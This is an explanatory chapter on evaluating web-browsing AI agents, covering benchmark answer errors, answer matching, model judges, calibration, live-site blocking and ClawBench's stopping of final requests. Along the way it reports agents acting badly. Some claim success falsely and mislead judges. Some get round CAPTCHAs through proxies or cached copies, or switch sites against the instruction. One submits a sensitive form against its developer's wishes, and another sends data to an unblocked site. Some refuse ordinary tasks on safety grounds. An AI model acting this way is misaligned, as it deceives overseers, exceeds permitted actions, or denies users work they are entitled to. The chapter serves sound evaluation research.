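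*FineVerify* (2026) gives a higher figure of 10 errors in 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Some of these questions contradicted their own answer or evidence, and others had several valid answers. A program helped find them by splitting each question into smaller ones and checking those against the evidence, and a case counted only if two human reviewers agreed. The program can also wrongly report errors. It once could not confirm that Finland was among the ten OECD countries with the most mammography machines per million people. The answer was correct, but the figures appeared only after a click that did not change the page's address.

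The 5% is best read as a minimum for those 200 questions, since the program may have missed other errors. Annotators had already checked BrowseComp-Plus by hand, so the original BrowseComp may contain a larger share of flawed questions. No one has published an audit of all 1,266 questions, so a gap of two or three points between strong agents could depend partly on which of them happened to give the stored answer to a flawed question.

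### Stricter rules in K-BrowseComp

*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of questions about Korea designed to prevent such problems. Native Korean speakers wrote and checked its main set of 300 questions. Each question must have one answer that does not change over time and involve at least four steps or conditions. The evidence must be text on public web pages, which rules out paid, private and downloaded sources. Writers could not use language models to create questions.

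The research team then checked every question by hand, including the intermediate facts and the cited pages. When a tested model gave a definite answer that differed from the stored one, the team investigated whether it also fitted the question. This can reveal that a question has more than one correct answer, but a correct answer that no model proposes can still go unnoticed.

K-BrowseComp has two question formats, which carry different risks. In the first, used for 160 questions, each step leads to the next, and the question has only one answer if each step has only one result. For example, one question starts from a poem in question 29 of a June 2018 mock exam, moves to the poet's tenth collection, and asks for the title of its thirteenth poem. It counts only collections published during the poet's lifetime, so a posthumous book cannot change which one is tenth.

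The other 140 questions combine separate conditions, as BrowseComp's often do. One asks for a song that is the fourth track on an album released in 2025, has a title of five Korean characters, and contains the word for "it's okay" seven times. Checking the stored answer takes a minute, but ruling out all other songs would mean finding every 2025 album whose fourth track has a five-character Korean title and reading that track's lyrics. A writer who wants a provably unique answer should therefore prefer a chain of steps, or include at least one condition with a short, complete list of candidates.

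Lee and colleagues also had an AI agent write 100 further questions, which they report separately. One filter requires a model to find the answer when given the source page. This shows that the page supports the answer, but it cannot detect a competing answer on another page. The last filter keeps a question only if two other models fail it, so it may favour flawed questions, as BrowseComp's difficulty tests do.

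### Marking with a program

GAIA marks answers by what Mialon and colleagues call quasi exact match. A program first puts the agent's answer *â* and the reference answer *a*\* into a standard form, N, which depends on whether the reference is a number, a string of text or a list. The score is 1 if the two then agree, and 0 otherwise:

score = 1 if N(*â*) = N(*a*\*), else 0

To prepare agents for this, the prompt includes formatting rules. Unless the question specifies otherwise, agents should write numbers without commas or units, write text without articles or abbreviations, and separate list items with commas. The first three rows below come from published GAIA examples, and the last two are inferred from these rules.

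| Type | Reference answer | Agent's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 89706.00 | $89706.00 | Correct, despite the dollar sign |
| List | orange, white | Orange, White | Correct, despite the capitals |
| List | green, white | Red, Yellow | Wrong |
| Text | Saint Petersburg | St. Petersburg | Probably wrong, although it is the same city |
| Number | 90 | 90 participants | Probably wrong, because the answer is no longer a plain number |

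Correct answers are most likely to be marked wrong when they are lists, because every item has to match. The question about gross savings therefore asks for the countries' most common English names. The World Bank's data use "Brunei Darussalam", and an agent that copied this name would probably fail even if it found the right countries. The question also asks for alphabetical order, as do the published questions whose answers are colours, so that agents that find the same items write the same list.

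The astronaut question shows how a correct answer can fail even when the agent follows the instructions exactly. The question asks for a comma as the thousands separator, so the agent should write "White; 5,876", but the stored answer is "White; 5876". If the program removes commas from numbers before comparing the two, the answer passes. If it first splits the text at every comma and semicolon, the agent's answer becomes three items ("White", "5" and "876") while the stored answer has two, and the agent scores 0.

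Reading the failed answers next to the stored ones can show whether an agent found the wrong fact or wrote the right one differently. This takes little time with GAIA's short answers. GAIA's scoring program, like those for simulated sites, gives the same answer the same mark every time.

### Marking with a model judge

BrowseComp instead uses a model judge, which extracts the final answer from the agent's response and checks whether it matches the reference answer. The judge can accept "Masato Kato" when the reference misspells the name, or an organisation's full name when the reference gives a shorter one. A near-exact text comparison would probably reject the answers in seven of the eight cases that Chen, Yuan and colleagues list. In the eighth, the answer differs from the reference only in punctuation.

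A judge's tolerance needs limits, however. The rules that Chen, Yuan and colleagues used, taken from another search agent's published code, allow for small typing errors and equivalent names. Under these rules, Modine should not have counted as correct when the stored answer was Kapoor, because they are different people. Either someone overrode the comparison, or the judge did not follow the rules. The decision was fair to the agent, but another team using only the stored answer would have marked the same reply wrong.

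Different papers also use different judges for the same benchmark:

| Work | Questions | How it marks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mialon and colleagues | GAIA | Program, by quasi exact match |
| BrowseMaster | GAIA | GPT-4o |
| Cai and colleagues | GAIA, 103 text-only questions | Qwen3-235B |
| BrowseMaster | BrowseComp, sample of 200 | xVerify-9B |
| Cai and colleagues | BrowseComp | GPT-4o |
| Chen, Ma and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-4.1 |
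| Lee and colleagues | K-BrowseComp | GPT-5.4-mini |

*BrowseMaster* (2025) uses a small specialised model to mark BrowseComp and GPT-4o to mark GAIA, while Cai and colleagues use GPT-4o for BrowseComp and a Qwen model for GAIA. Neither uses GAIA's own marking program. A model judge would probably accept "St. Petersburg", so an agent can gain points on GAIA simply because its developers chose a more tolerant marking method.

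Measuring the size of this effect requires marking the same answers both ways. Judges should rarely disagree about a clear date or name, and it is encouraging that GPT-4 agreed closely with people on WebArena answers. But that test covered only 40 answers from a different benchmark, so it cannot rule out a difference of a point or two. A tester who saves every final answer can have a single judge mark all the agents again with little extra work, because the judge doesn't have to browse.

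### Confidence and calibration error

BrowseComp also prompts the agent to give its confidence in its answer as a percentage. This confidence does not affect the score, so a lucky guess gets full credit. Testers use the percentages to calculate the calibration error, which measures how far an agent's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy.

Chen, Ma and colleagues calculate it in the same way as Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The method sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence. If group *b* contains *n*_b of the *N* answers, with an average confidence of conf_b and an accuracy of acc_b, then

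calibration error = √( Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × (acc_b − conf_b)² )

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence for 50 of them and gets 30 right, an accuracy of 60%. It states 40% confidence for the other 50 and gets 20 right, an accuracy of 40%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 for the first group and 0 for the second, so the calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0), or about 21%. An agent whose confidence always matched its accuracy would score 0%.

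An agent can have a low calibration error and still be bad at the task. If it is right 10% of the time and always states 10% confidence, its calibration error is zero. On K-BrowseComp, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were almost equally accurate, at 30.67% and 30.00%, but their calibration errors were 37.88% and 17.72%. DeepSeek's confidence would be the better guide for a user who has to decide which answers to check.

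Greater accuracy does not always bring better calibration. When Chen, Ma and colleagues gave o3 a better search tool, its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 49.28% to 63.49%, but its calibration error also rose, from 12.58% to 16.77%. Among the stronger models, GPT-4.1 with the keyword search tool was the worst calibrated. It answered 14.58% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 68.96%, which suggests that it typically claimed to be about 80% sure of its answers.

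Mistakes in the benchmark affect this measure too. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong, an agent that was always right and always 100% confident would appear to have a calibration error of 5%.

### What a short answer leaves out

GAIA marks only the final answer. Mialon and colleagues explain that different routes to an answer can be equally good and that there is no simple way to grade them. The final answer therefore cannot show whether the agent used the web. In their tests, GPT-4 without tools answered some questions that annotators had needed a browser to answer, mostly because it had memorised facts needed along the way.

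An agent can also reach an answer on weak evidence. Cai and colleagues published notes from a BrowseComp run in which the agent had to find a podcast mentioned in the acknowledgements of a doctoral thesis. The agent searched many times for the wording of the acknowledgements and chose a podcast largely because of snippets in the search results, one of which it described in a summary as "mashed-up". If the podcast is correct, the run gets the same mark as one in which the agent read the thesis.

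A fixed corpus allows a partial check, because people have already labelled the documents that support each answer. Chen, Ma and colleagues could measure how many of these an agent found and cited. With the better search tool, an average of 91.8% of o3's citations pointed to labelled evidence, but they covered only 56.2% of the available evidence. On the live web, a tester would first have to find and label the supporting pages, and an agent might still use a good page that nobody had labelled.

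The method gives no partial credit either. An agent that names Ed White but gets the time wrong by one minute scores 0, the same as an agent that never finds the photograph.

Short answers suit only tasks whose result is a fact. GAIA leaves out actions such as making bookings and posting comments, and Mialon and colleagues refer readers who want to test such actions to closed environments. On a live site, an agent that reports "booked" may have chosen the wrong date or never pressed the final button, and comparing its report with a stored answer would not reveal the mistake.

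## Running the agent on websites the tester does not control

When an agent fails a task on a live website, the website may be partly to blame. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The agent finds the right page, which gives a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge but has no information about tax, so it cannot tell whether the stay fits the budget, however carefully it reads. They argue that a failure on a live site mixes the agent's limits with the site's restrictions and gaps. Their study therefore keeps the shopping task fixed and compares merchants instead of agents.

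After a failed run, a tester can repeat it, exclude the task for every agent, or count the failure. Repeating failed runs can inflate a score. If an agent completes a task half the time and the tester repeats every failed run once, the expected success rate on that task rises from 50% to 75%. A retry is fair only if the tester has a reason for it other than the bad result, such as a crashed browser, and applies the same rule to every agent.

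| What differs between runs | How it shows in the trajectory | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | The same query returns different links | Count the result |
| Location and language | Another currency or language, or a page asking for the visitor's country | Fix the location, and exclude sites the network cannot reach |
| Time of day, stock and prices | A different answer on the same page, or "sold out" | Mark against what the site showed during the run |
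| Page variants | Menus and buttons in other places | Count the result |
| Consent banners and pop-ups | Clicks that leave the page unchanged | Count the failure |
| Slow or failed loading | A blank page, an error code or a time-out | Retry if the page also fails in an ordinary browser |
| CAPTCHAs and blocked addresses | A puzzle, "access denied" or a nearly empty page | Report as blocked, separately from failures |

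These defaults suit a test of how useful an agent would be to an ordinary user. A tester who only wants to compare how well two models read and operate pages could reasonably exclude more.

### When the site shows something different

Search results have no correct version for a tester to restore. Fang and colleagues ran their experiments twice in roughly the same period and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, and testing agents close together in time means they use much the same search engine, but the scores still aren't comparable with those from a year earlier.

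*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where a user submits a task, two randomly chosen models attempt it in the same harness, and the user votes for the better run. Users also marked individual steps as correct or incorrect. The team used these notes to choose three recurring problems to study: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners, and going directly to a web address instead of searching first. The third concerns search, which models use in different ways.

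For the last of these, they gave five models 100 trivia questions. DeepSeek-R1 used the harness's built-in Google search on 98 of them. Llama-4 Maverick typed its query into Google's own page on 26, which probably exposes it to more banners and CAPTCHAs. Only one run, by o4-mini, went straight to Wikipedia. The agents navigated directly to a site much more often in the users' own tasks (77 of 218 annotated steps), probably because many of those tasks named a website. Half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's trivia runs are listed only as "failed", so it is unclear whether the model, the harness or the website was responsible.

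The visitor's location can change the currency as well as the language. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked 330 online shops from a network in Ontario, for an order to be delivered to New York. Thirty shops showed prices in Canadian dollars or pounds when a simple program downloaded their pages, but only ten did when an automated browser loaded them. An agent with a budget of 50 US dollars could wrongly reject an item listed at 60 Canadian dollars. Testers should therefore use the same network, browser and language settings for every agent.

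Fang and colleagues dropped sites that their network could not open because of its location or blocked addresses. Retrying from the same network would not have helped, and counting these tasks as failures would have penalised the agent for a limitation of the tester's network. However, the score no longer covers the full benchmark, and the remaining sites may be easier than average. Fang and colleagues published a list of the dropped sites, so other testers can use the same subset.

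Changes in prices, stock or timetables can alter a task's correct answer within hours. In one task that Anupam and colleagues collected, the agent must find the last available train that day from Cardiff Central to Barry Docks. Late in the evening there may be no train left. The tester should mark the answer against the screenshots from that run, since a second run would produce another day's timetable. If a product is sold out, it is fairest to exclude the task for every agent tested that day. If a task can never be completed again, the tester should repair or replace it.

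The merchant study's team also repeated 21,120 checks a day later, such as whether a page stated the terms for returns, and 323 (1.5%) had a different result. Access to the product page changed at 13 of the 330 shops, most often because robots.txt was unreachable on one of the days, which would not stop an agent that ignores the file. However, the checks did not record whether a price had changed, so they probably understate how often the answer to a shopping task changes.

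Sites also test several layouts at once by showing them to different visitors. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured the effect of layout alone. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, gave each six designs from different eras of the web, and kept the content and the 231 task goals the same. One small model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, completed 2.6% of the tasks on its worst design and 21.4% on its best when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links. When it received the page's code instead, the range narrowed to 20.4% to 27.8%.

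Two layouts of one modern site would differ much less than designs from different eras, and stronger models may be less affected by such differences. People scored 97.1% on all six designs, which is a good reason to count failures caused by a site's design against the agent. The tester still needs the screenshots, because otherwise a redesign between two tests could be mistaken for a change in the agent.

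### Consent banners and slow pages

Anupam and colleagues studied banners by writing 80 tasks for the BBC's website, which reliably showed their agents a privacy notice. A model then labelled what happened in each run.

| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it, if noticed | Reported finishing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 4% |
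| o4-mini | 91% | 18% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 54% |

DeepSeek-R1 cannot process images, so it received only a list of the page's elements. Anupam and colleagues conclude that it misleads users, because it reports success without closing the banner. However, the labels record only whether the agent said it had finished. The agent may have read the headlines from the page's code despite the banner, in which case some of its reports were true. Comparing its answers with the BBC's pages would show whether they were.

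If an agent fails a task because of a banner, it is usually fair to count the failure, since ordinary visitors also see the banner and can close it with one click. A tester who doesn't want banners to affect the results can close them before the agent starts, as long as they do this for every agent.

The cause of a slow or broken page is harder to identify. In one BrowserArena run, an agent opened Amazon's list of bestselling fiction and received a "throttling error", which usually means that a site has received too many requests. The agent refreshed the page, but the error remained. The cause may have been the agent's own requests or those from other runs that the tester had started from the same IP address.

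The harness affects the result too. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the harness sent the error message back to the model when an action failed, and each new attempt used one of the 15 steps. An unstable page therefore left the agent fewer steps for the task. The experiments with added network errors showed that some agents recover once their prompt tells them to refresh, so the agent should have the first chance to recover. The tester can then repeat the run if the harness crashed or if the same page fails in an ordinary browser, and exclude the task for all agents if the site stays down.

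### CAPTCHAs and blocked addresses

Blocking is common enough to affect scores. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues, whose company has a commercial interest in assessing merchants, tried to open the home pages of 555 merchants with two programs that identified themselves as automated. Both programs failed to read the page at 105 sites (18.9%). Both failed at 8% of sports and venue sites, 29% of retail sites and 43% of travel sites, although the travel group had only 35 sites.

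The choice of browser matters as well as the choice of model. The websites of an airline, a resort and a hotel blocked both programs from the pages that listed their offers. All three sites opened normally in a person's own browser, which an AI assistant operated while the person approved each step. The study did not test an automated visitor that hid its identity, so it cannot show whether the sites blocked the programs because they identified themselves openly or because of something else about them.

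Blocks are also easy to miss. One site sent its CAPTCHA page with a success status code, and the team's software first recorded the page as readable. Twenty-five sites served the simple download program but blocked the automated browser, and ten did the opposite. A harness that uses both could therefore read a site in one step and find it blocked in the next.

Testers handle blocked tasks in different ways. He et al. excluded sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, for technical reasons. They also told the agent to look elsewhere for the information if it met a CAPTCHA anyway, out of respect for the site's rules. Excluding these sites keeps the score focused on how well the agent uses pages, but real users may need those sites.

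*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks such as orders and bookings, counts an unsolved CAPTCHA as a failure. This brings the score closer to what a user would experience, but it also makes the score depend on the tester's network and favours agents that get around a site's defences. Retrying through a proxy, which gives the visitor a different IP address, has similar problems. Anupam and colleagues note that changing proxies regularly might reduce the number of CAPTCHAs, but the score would then depend partly on the proxies.

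How an agent reacts to a CAPTCHA varies widely between models. Anupam and colleagues set 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which consistently showed their system a CAPTCHA, and counted the runs in which each model tried a given workaround:

| Workaround | Claude 3.7 | Llama-4 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Google for another link to the site | 77% | 61% | 100% | 43% | 95% |
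| Try the mobile version | 0% | 0% | 59% | 0% | 6% |
| Look for Google's saved copy | 0% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 2% |
| Use a different website | 60% | 23% | 5% | 15% | 32% |

In a few runs, o4-mini also tried public proxies and the Internet Archive. Anupam and colleagues take its wider range of strategies as a sign that it is better at getting past CAPTCHAs, but they counted attempts rather than successes.

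The last row of the table shows why testers need a rule about switching sites. A user who wants the cheapest hotel in Houston might be happy with a price from another travel site, but the task said "on Expedia". Claude switched sites in 60% of its runs. If those runs found the answer elsewhere, a strict grader would fail them, while a lenient one might pass them.

A tester can avoid choosing between exclusion and failure by reporting a range. Suppose an agent attempts *N* tasks, completes *P* and is blocked on *U*. Its success rate would have been between

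*P* / *N* and (*P* + *U*) / *N*

if nothing had blocked it. For example, an agent that completes 150 of 300 tasks, fails 110 and is blocked on 40 has a range of 50% to 63.3%. Excluding the blocked tasks would give 57.7%. The upper limit is generous because it assumes that the agent would have completed every blocked task. The range also ignores chance, which needs separate error bars.

This adapts a method that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues use to assess merchants and credit to Gao and Zhou's work on agent benchmarks. Two of their merchant assessments scored 50 out of 100. The first used 90% of the planned evidence and had a range of 45 to 55. The second used only 15%, because a barrier had hidden most pages, and had a range of 7.5 to 92.5.

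### Tasks that place orders or submit forms

Mistakes on live sites can affect other people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website against its developer's wishes. The company then cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. ClawBench has 153 tasks on 144 live sites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. It tries to make them safe by letting the agent use the real site and stopping only its final request.

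Zhang and colleagues asked people which websites they regularly used and what they did there, then turned the answers into tasks. They removed tasks that only involved looking something up, tasks that required a code sent to a phone, an identity check or a real payment with no safe stopping point, and tasks with several irreversible steps.

One of the remaining tasks asks the agent to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle, with four possible times for a one-hour meeting, and to invite four people. It works as follows:

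1. A person first does the task in the same recording setup and identifies the request that would create the poll. The testers store its address pattern, its type and the data it must contain.
2. The agent starts in a new browser with no cookies or history. It has a disposable email address, an invented user's personal details and 30 minutes.
3. A browser extension and a monitoring program watch the outgoing traffic. They let page loads, searches and logins through.
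4. When the agent submits the poll, the software recognises the stored request, saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches Doodle. The site creates no poll and sends no invitations.
5. A model judge compares the agent's run and the blocked request with the person's run.

The open model Qwen 3.5 submitted the poll after about four and a half minutes. Before submitting it, the model created a Doodle account, which the block does not prevent.

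The software stopped the final request in all 153 human runs and wrongly blocked no page navigation. In the agents' 1,224 runs, it stopped 111 such requests. Zhang and colleagues also examined 177,687 other requests of types that can change data on a site. They inspected by hand the 464 that contained words such as "submit" or "payment" and found none that had an irreversible effect. A search for such words could miss a message sent under a more neutral name.

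A larger gap is that the block recognises only the request stored for each task. One agent that was supposed to submit a rental application on Zillow turned instead to a contact message on another rental site, which would not match the stored request and so would not be blocked. Testers who copy this method should also restrict which sites the agent can send data to.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the instruction, both runs and the blocked request. Each run's record includes a video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages and its browser actions. The agent passes if it reaches an equivalent final step with the right data, by any route. For purchases, it has a fake credit card and must press the payment button even though the payment will fail. If creating an account requires a phone number, the agent can still pass by completing everything before that point. This exception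 is reasonable because the agent has no phone. However, an agent that cannot solve a CAPTCHA fails, even though the site has stopped it in much the same way.

| Model | Success rate | Median tool calls per run | Runs that reached the time limit without passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | 5.2% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | 10.5% |
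| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | 7.2% |

There were 68 tasks that no model completed, and no task was completed by all eight. Some of the low scores have causes other than difficulty with websites. In at least half of its runs, GPT-5.4 sent no web requests, so it never opened a site. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents refuse such tasks on safety grounds. GLM-5 ran out of time in almost half of its runs, and a longer limit might have raised its score.

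Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and found that websites' defences against automated visitors had contributed to eight. If the same share applied to all 102 of its failures, excluding the affected tasks would raise its success rate from 33% to about 42%. The agents were easy to recognise because they left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with about 200 for people, and did not move the mouse.

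The blocking software may also have caused some failures. On the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, Sonnet 4.6 put the right products in the basket and began to fill in the delivery address. The run ended after 173 seconds, partway through the street name. Zhang and colleagues present this as a failure to take the last step. But they also report that the software had matched an automatic request that the checkout page sent while the address was still empty. A match can end the run, so the software may have stopped the agent while it was still working.

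Passes can also be doubtful. On Insurify, an American insurance comparison site, Qwen 3.5 entered its invented user's Toronto postcode. The site rejected it, so the agent entered a New York ZIP code and got quotes. The judge passed the run, although the quotes would have been of little use to a real user living in Toronto.

Human reviewers checked the judge by marking all 153 runs from each of two models. They agreed with it on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed ten runs and the reviewers passed 13, but they disagreed on 23, so they had no passes in common and agreed only on failures. For Sonnet 4.6, the totals were 51 and 53 passes, and by the same calculation 47 were shared. The judge's pass rate can therefore be close to the reviewers' even when the judge passes the wrong runs.

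### What to record for each run

de Valois-Franklin and colleagues keep 30 fields for each observation. They added the network location only after their pilot study, which had not recorded it. Combining their fields with ClawBench's recordings and the problems above gives the following list for a web agent, with passwords and personal data removed before publication:

- the date, time and time zone, the network's location, and whether the address belonged to a home, a data centre or a proxy
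- the language and currency that the site showed
- the versions of the model, harness and browser, with the prompt, window size, and step and time limits
- whether the browser started logged in or with cookies, and whether it identified itself as automated
- the exact instruction, the starting page and the version of the task set, with a list of excluded sites and tasks and the reason for each exclusion
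- every search query and the results it returned
- every action, with the address and a screenshot of the resulting page
- every error, CAPTCHA or refusal, with the site's response code
- every retry, what triggered it and how the earlier attempt ended
- why the run stopped, such as a final answer, a refusal by the agent, a time limit, a crash or a blocked final request
- the final answer and, for orders and forms, the data the agent tried to submit
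- the verdict, with "blocked" kept separate from "failed", and the person or program that gave it

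## Judging tasks that have no stored answer

In WebVoyager, He and colleagues could give stable answers to fewer than a quarter of the tasks, so a person or a model has to read each trajectory and decide whether the agent did what the instruction asked. For instance, many recipes could satisfy a request for a vegetarian lasagna with courgettes and a rating of at least four stars. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the errors can change a published score by ten points or more.

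### WebVoyager's judge

He et al. relied mainly on people to judge runs. Each judge saw every screenshot and action in a run and marked it a success or a failure. For 300 tasks, three people judged each run separately and then settled on one label.

To make marking cheaper, the team also tried GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. It received the task, the agent's final answer and the last *k* screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Its verdicts came closer to the human labels as it saw more of the run:

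| Screenshots shown | Runs passed by GPT-4V | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 47.7% | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last two | 55.3% | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last three | 54.3% | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% | 0.70 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the fact that two markers would sometimes agree by luck. If *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each marker passes a run, then

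κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In the bottom row, *o* is 0.853 and kappa is 0.70, which implies that *e*, the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.51. GPT-4V achieved 34 of the remaining 49 percentage points. The correction matters most when nearly all runs have the same result. If 90 of 100 runs fail, a judge that marks every run as failed without looking agrees with people 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

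The three human markers also had a kappa of 0.7 before they discussed their verdicts, measured with a version of kappa for more than two markers. GPT-4V therefore agreed with the labels they settled on after discussion about as well as the markers had first agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the judge is reliable on runs like these, which had at most 15 steps.

The choice of judge still affected the results. He and colleagues built their agent on three different models and had each model mark all three versions:

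| Judge | Score for the GPT-4V agent | Score for the Claude 3 Opus agent | Score for the GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.1% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.1% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 55.4% | 64.1% |

Each judge gave its highest score to the agent built on the same model. Claude 3 Opus scored its own agent almost seven points above the GPT-4o agent, while GPT-4o scored the Claude agent almost nine points below its own. A tester can reduce the risk of a biased judge by choosing one unrelated to any of the agents and by having people mark some runs from each agent.

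### Online-Mind2Web and WebJudge

A person needs at most five steps for 83 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, six to ten for 143, and eleven or more for the other 74. Xue and colleagues had at least two people judge every run by six agents, with a third to settle disagreements. Repeating this for every new agent would be expensive, so they also built WebJudge, which uses a model to judge runs.

Suppose the task is to find a restaurant in a certain city with a rating of at least four stars. WebJudge marks the run in three steps:

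1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, here the city and the minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold, such as the one that shows the rating filter.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions, and decides between success and failure.

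Unlike WebVoyager's judge, WebJudge does not receive the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues left it out because some agents do not give one, and because false claims in these answers often led WebVoyager's judge to pass failed runs. As a result, an agent that opens the right page but reports the wrong price could still pass.

| Agent | Success rate, marked by people | Success rate, marked by WebJudge | Agreement on individual runs |
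|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |

These figures are for WebJudge running on OpenAI's o4-mini. On average, it agreed with human judgments on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from the human ones by 3.8 points. It marked about 44 of SeeAct's 300 runs differently from people, but the wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancelled out, so the two success rates are almost the same. The errors did not cancel out for Claude Computer Use 3.7, and Operator's lead over it grew from 5 points under human scoring to 11 under WebJudge.

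WebVoyager's judge did worse on these runs, agreeing with people 78.7% of the time when it used o4-mini and 73.9% when it used GPT-4o. Longer runs probably explain much of the drop from the 85.3% that He and colleagues measured. Operator's runs often had more than 100 screenshots, and the judge's agreement with people fell as the runs got longer. WebJudge stayed fairly reliable up to about 80 steps because it filters the screenshots first.

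### Why the scores fell so far

The developers of several of these agents reported much higher scores on WebVoyager. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) collected those scores in *Emergence WebVoyager* and looked at how each team had marked its runs.

| Agent | Reported WebVoyager score | How the developers marked it | Online-Mind2Web score, marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | A model, then people for runs it did not pass | 30.0% |
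| Operator | 87% | Unknown | 61.3% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | One person per task | 28.0% |

Browser Use's manual checks could only raise its score. People reviewed the runs that the model had labelled "failure" or "unknown" and could change them to "success", but nobody reviewed the runs already labelled "success", so any run wrongly given that label still counted.

However, people marked Agent-E on both benchmarks, so errors by model judges cannot explain its 45-point fall. Google's Project Mariner also scored 83.5% on WebVoyager with three people marking each task. Most of the fall therefore probably comes from differences in the tasks and rules. The simple search agent described earlier did more than twice as well on WebVoyager as on Online-Mind2Web, and the agents in the main Online-Mind2Web test were told not to use Google Search.

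### Instructions that people can mark consistently

Markers sometimes disagree because the task is ambiguous. Akkil and colleagues give the example of an instruction to search for the latest preprints on quantum computing. One marker might pass an agent that only runs the search, while another might expect it to open a preprint and name it in the answer.

Two annotators checked all 643 WebVoyager tasks for such problems, and the team then wrote a revised set of 535. Besides replacing fixed dates, they made changes like these:

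| Problem | Original task | Revised task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can switch to an easier site | Find a vegetarian lasagna recipe | Find it on Allrecipes, and fail if the recipe comes from elsewhere |
| The verb asks for more than the writer meant | "Book" a hotel near the Louvre | "Find" a hotel near the Louvre |
| The answer depends on the time of the run | Find locksmiths that are "open now" | Find locksmiths that are open at 10 a.m. |
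| A model may know the answer already | Find the men's 100-metre world record | Replaced with harder tasks, such as finding a target in an Adobe earnings release |

Each task also has written success criteria, which list acceptable variations of the answer and any actions the agent must take. These criteria are needed even after the rewording, because the hotel task still asks for a "highly-rated" hotel without saying what rating is high enough.

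Pairs of annotators agreed on 95.9% of verdicts. Akkil and colleagues do not report kappa, but if both annotators passed about 69% of runs, chance agreement would be about 57% and kappa about 0.90. WebVoyager's original annotators had a much lower kappa of 0.7.

Operator scored 68.6% on the revised benchmark, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported on the original. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. The revised set has harder tasks and counts switching sites as a failure, so the 18-point difference does not measure past marking errors. OpenAI also removed some of the original tasks without saying which. The revised benchmark comes from Emergence AI, which develops the competing Agent-E, so a test by an independent team would be useful.

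### What model judges get wrong

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares judges with experts on 1,302 runs by four models across five benchmarks. Most of the tasks ran on sites set up for testing, but 33 of the 351 used the live web. Six experts labelled the runs, and they agreed 89.3% of the time on a sample that two of them marked.

The team tested 12 judges and looked mainly at precision, the share of a judge's passes that the experts agreed with. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of its passes were wrong. The benchmarks' own checking programs had a higher precision, 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the real successes, compared with 83.1% for the GPT-4o judge.

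Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting what the agent said. In one run, the agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the right cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then said it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this. A judge that saw no screenshots passed an agent that had opened a product in the wrong row, because the agent had described it as the right one.

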